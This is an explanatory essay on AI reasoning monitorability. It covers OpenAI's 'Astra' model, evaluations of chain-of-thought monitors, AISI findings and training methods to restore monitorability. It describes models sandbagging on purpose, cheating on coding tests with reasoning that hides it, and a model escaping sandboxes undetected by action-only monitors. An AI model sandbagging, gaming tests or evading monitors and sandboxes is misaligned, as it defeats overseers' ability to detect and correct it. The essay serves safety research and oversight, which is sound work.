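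### The report that Astra is a looped model

The claim that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some layers more than once per token, comes from a report in The Information, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to the report, the technique improves the model's performance but means it will reveal less of its "thinking". The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called this, if true, possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

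Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to its architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues' later finding makes it plausible that architecture played some part. To measure how much, OpenAI would have to compare models with and without the technique at the same perplexity.

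### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

These concerns are about losing chain-of-thought monitoring, which has worked well. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described such monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Pachocki co-wrote the paper. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that the paper also recommended that developers evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice such a report becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

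OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, made the case for reading the reasoning much stronger. It introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which come in three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt and test whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. In one, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and the monitor looks for signs that it is getting answers wrong on purpose.
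- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and test whether the monitor can find the steps the model must have taken.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result. If a model passes the tests in an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated.

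The accompanying paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor's score is the rate at which it flags cases that have the property, multiplied by the rate at which it leaves alone cases that don't. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

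The score doesn't depend on how often models misbehave, so researchers can use it to compare models even if one cheats more often than another. For the same reason, a high score doesn't guarantee a practical monitor. With both rates at 99%, the score is 0.98, but if only one case in a thousand involves misbehaviour, about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and monitorability was generally low when monitors saw only actions or short chains of thought. The action-only result matters most here because Guan and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how much monitorability would remain if developers lost the chain of thought entirely.

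Guan and colleagues don't require the chain of thought to be faithful, only informative about the property that the monitor is looking for.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about 100. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computation and sacrifices a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them was well off the trend.

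Less than a year before Astra, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs, and Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason to worry about the trends up to then.

### The decline in 2026

The system card for Astra reports lower scores than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, meaning that when Astra misbehaved, its chain of thought contained less evidence of it. Astra also writes less reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that short chains of thought are harder to monitor. OpenAI wrote that if later generations show similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

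The decline varied by type of monitor. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with earlier models, and Korbak said that monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, which OpenAI uses in practice, still worked reliably.

AISI's results cover more developers. In May 2026, AISI predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode without intervention. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

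One of AISI's tests suggests that monitoring actions is not a reliable substitute. AISI placed models in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do, and tested whether a monitor with access only to the agent's actions would detect an escape. According to Phoenix Tech, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the deployed model might behave differently. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

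### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they lose. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. They try to maximise the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. This quantity measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

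To estimate it, they sample several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for pair i is

r(i) = (1/|o(i)|) × [log p(o(i) | x, z(i)) − log p̄(o(i))]

where |o(i)| is the output's length in tokens and p̄(o(i)) is the output's average probability over all the sampled chains of thought. Suppose there are two chains, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after both chains, the reward is zero, because reading the chain doesn't help anyone predict it.

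The method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of chains, so training concentrates on the rest. It also limits how much the model can change its output after a given chain of thought. Without this limit, the model could earn the reward by giving its words new meanings that no monitor would understand. The training uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour.

A more informative chain of thought won't necessarily help with the property a monitor cares about. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper on the idea, shows why. If Y is a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, then

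I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The monitor needs the first term on the right, but training can also raise the total by increasing the second, for instance if the reasoning reveals more about the program's variable names. In that paper's experiments, monitors still generally became more accurate as the total increased.

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on models whose chains of thought had become less useful. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, then had another language model rate how complete and readable its reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, brevity training had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56.3% of that loss, or less than 0.2 points, and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 23.6% of a 0.24-point loss.

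The second test is more convincing because it measures whether a monitor catches cheating. The researchers started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that often passed a programming task's visible tests but failed hidden ones, and whose reasoning rarely revealed this. The last column of the table applies Guan and colleagues' metric to the results.

| Training | Cheating detected | False alarms | g-mean² |
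|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Information reward, no limit on changes | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| Information reward with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

Another version, rewarded only for longer reasoning, wrote chains about as long as the full method's, but the monitor detected just 3.9% of its cheating. The full method must therefore have changed the content of the reasoning.

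Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit because it causes few false alarms and solves more of the tasks honestly, although the version without the limit does better on g-mean². Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

Synthetic documents in the training data had made the third test model's reasoning less monitorable. In their summary, also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that monitorability improved in all three cases, and also in models that nobody had deliberately degraded.

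The reward provides a weaker training signal when a model doesn't need its chain of thought. If Astra would produce the same output whatever it had written, every chain would give that output the same probability, and every reward would be zero. Training of this kind may therefore be least effective on problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Tests on models with a long no-CoT horizon could show how serious this limit is.

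### Where hidden-state probes could help

The more a model works out in its hidden states, the less an observer can learn from its text, and the more useful reading those states directly becomes. OpenAI's system card lists monitoring a model's internal activations among the alternatives the company is investigating.

The success probes in earlier sections predict whether an answer will be right. OpenAI, AISI and Anwar and colleagues all tested whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour, which those probes would not do as they stand. A success probe could give a high score to an agent that is about to complete a forbidden task, and it should give a low score to an honest mistake. A decline in monitorability also does not show that a model has become better at assessing its own chances of success.

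Growth in no-CoT ability affects how to interpret an early forecast of success. In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, a probe could predict success on olympiad problems at a point where Llama-3.1-8B seldom gave its eventual answer. Astra might already have the answer at that point if the problem is within its no-CoT horizon. On a harder problem, the same probe score could only be a forecast. A model that can answer silently may not always do so when it has room to write. DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy questions could be decoded early, which is consistent with silent answering, but researchers have published no comparable probe results for Astra.

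Training can make a model's text and its hidden states more informative at the same time. When Anwar and colleagues applied their training to models with undamaged chains of thought, both text monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks.

Guan and colleagues designed their evaluations to work with any kind of observation, including activations, so OpenAI could run a text monitor and a hidden-state probe on the same 24 environments and measure how much of the evidence missing from Astra's text the probe recovers.
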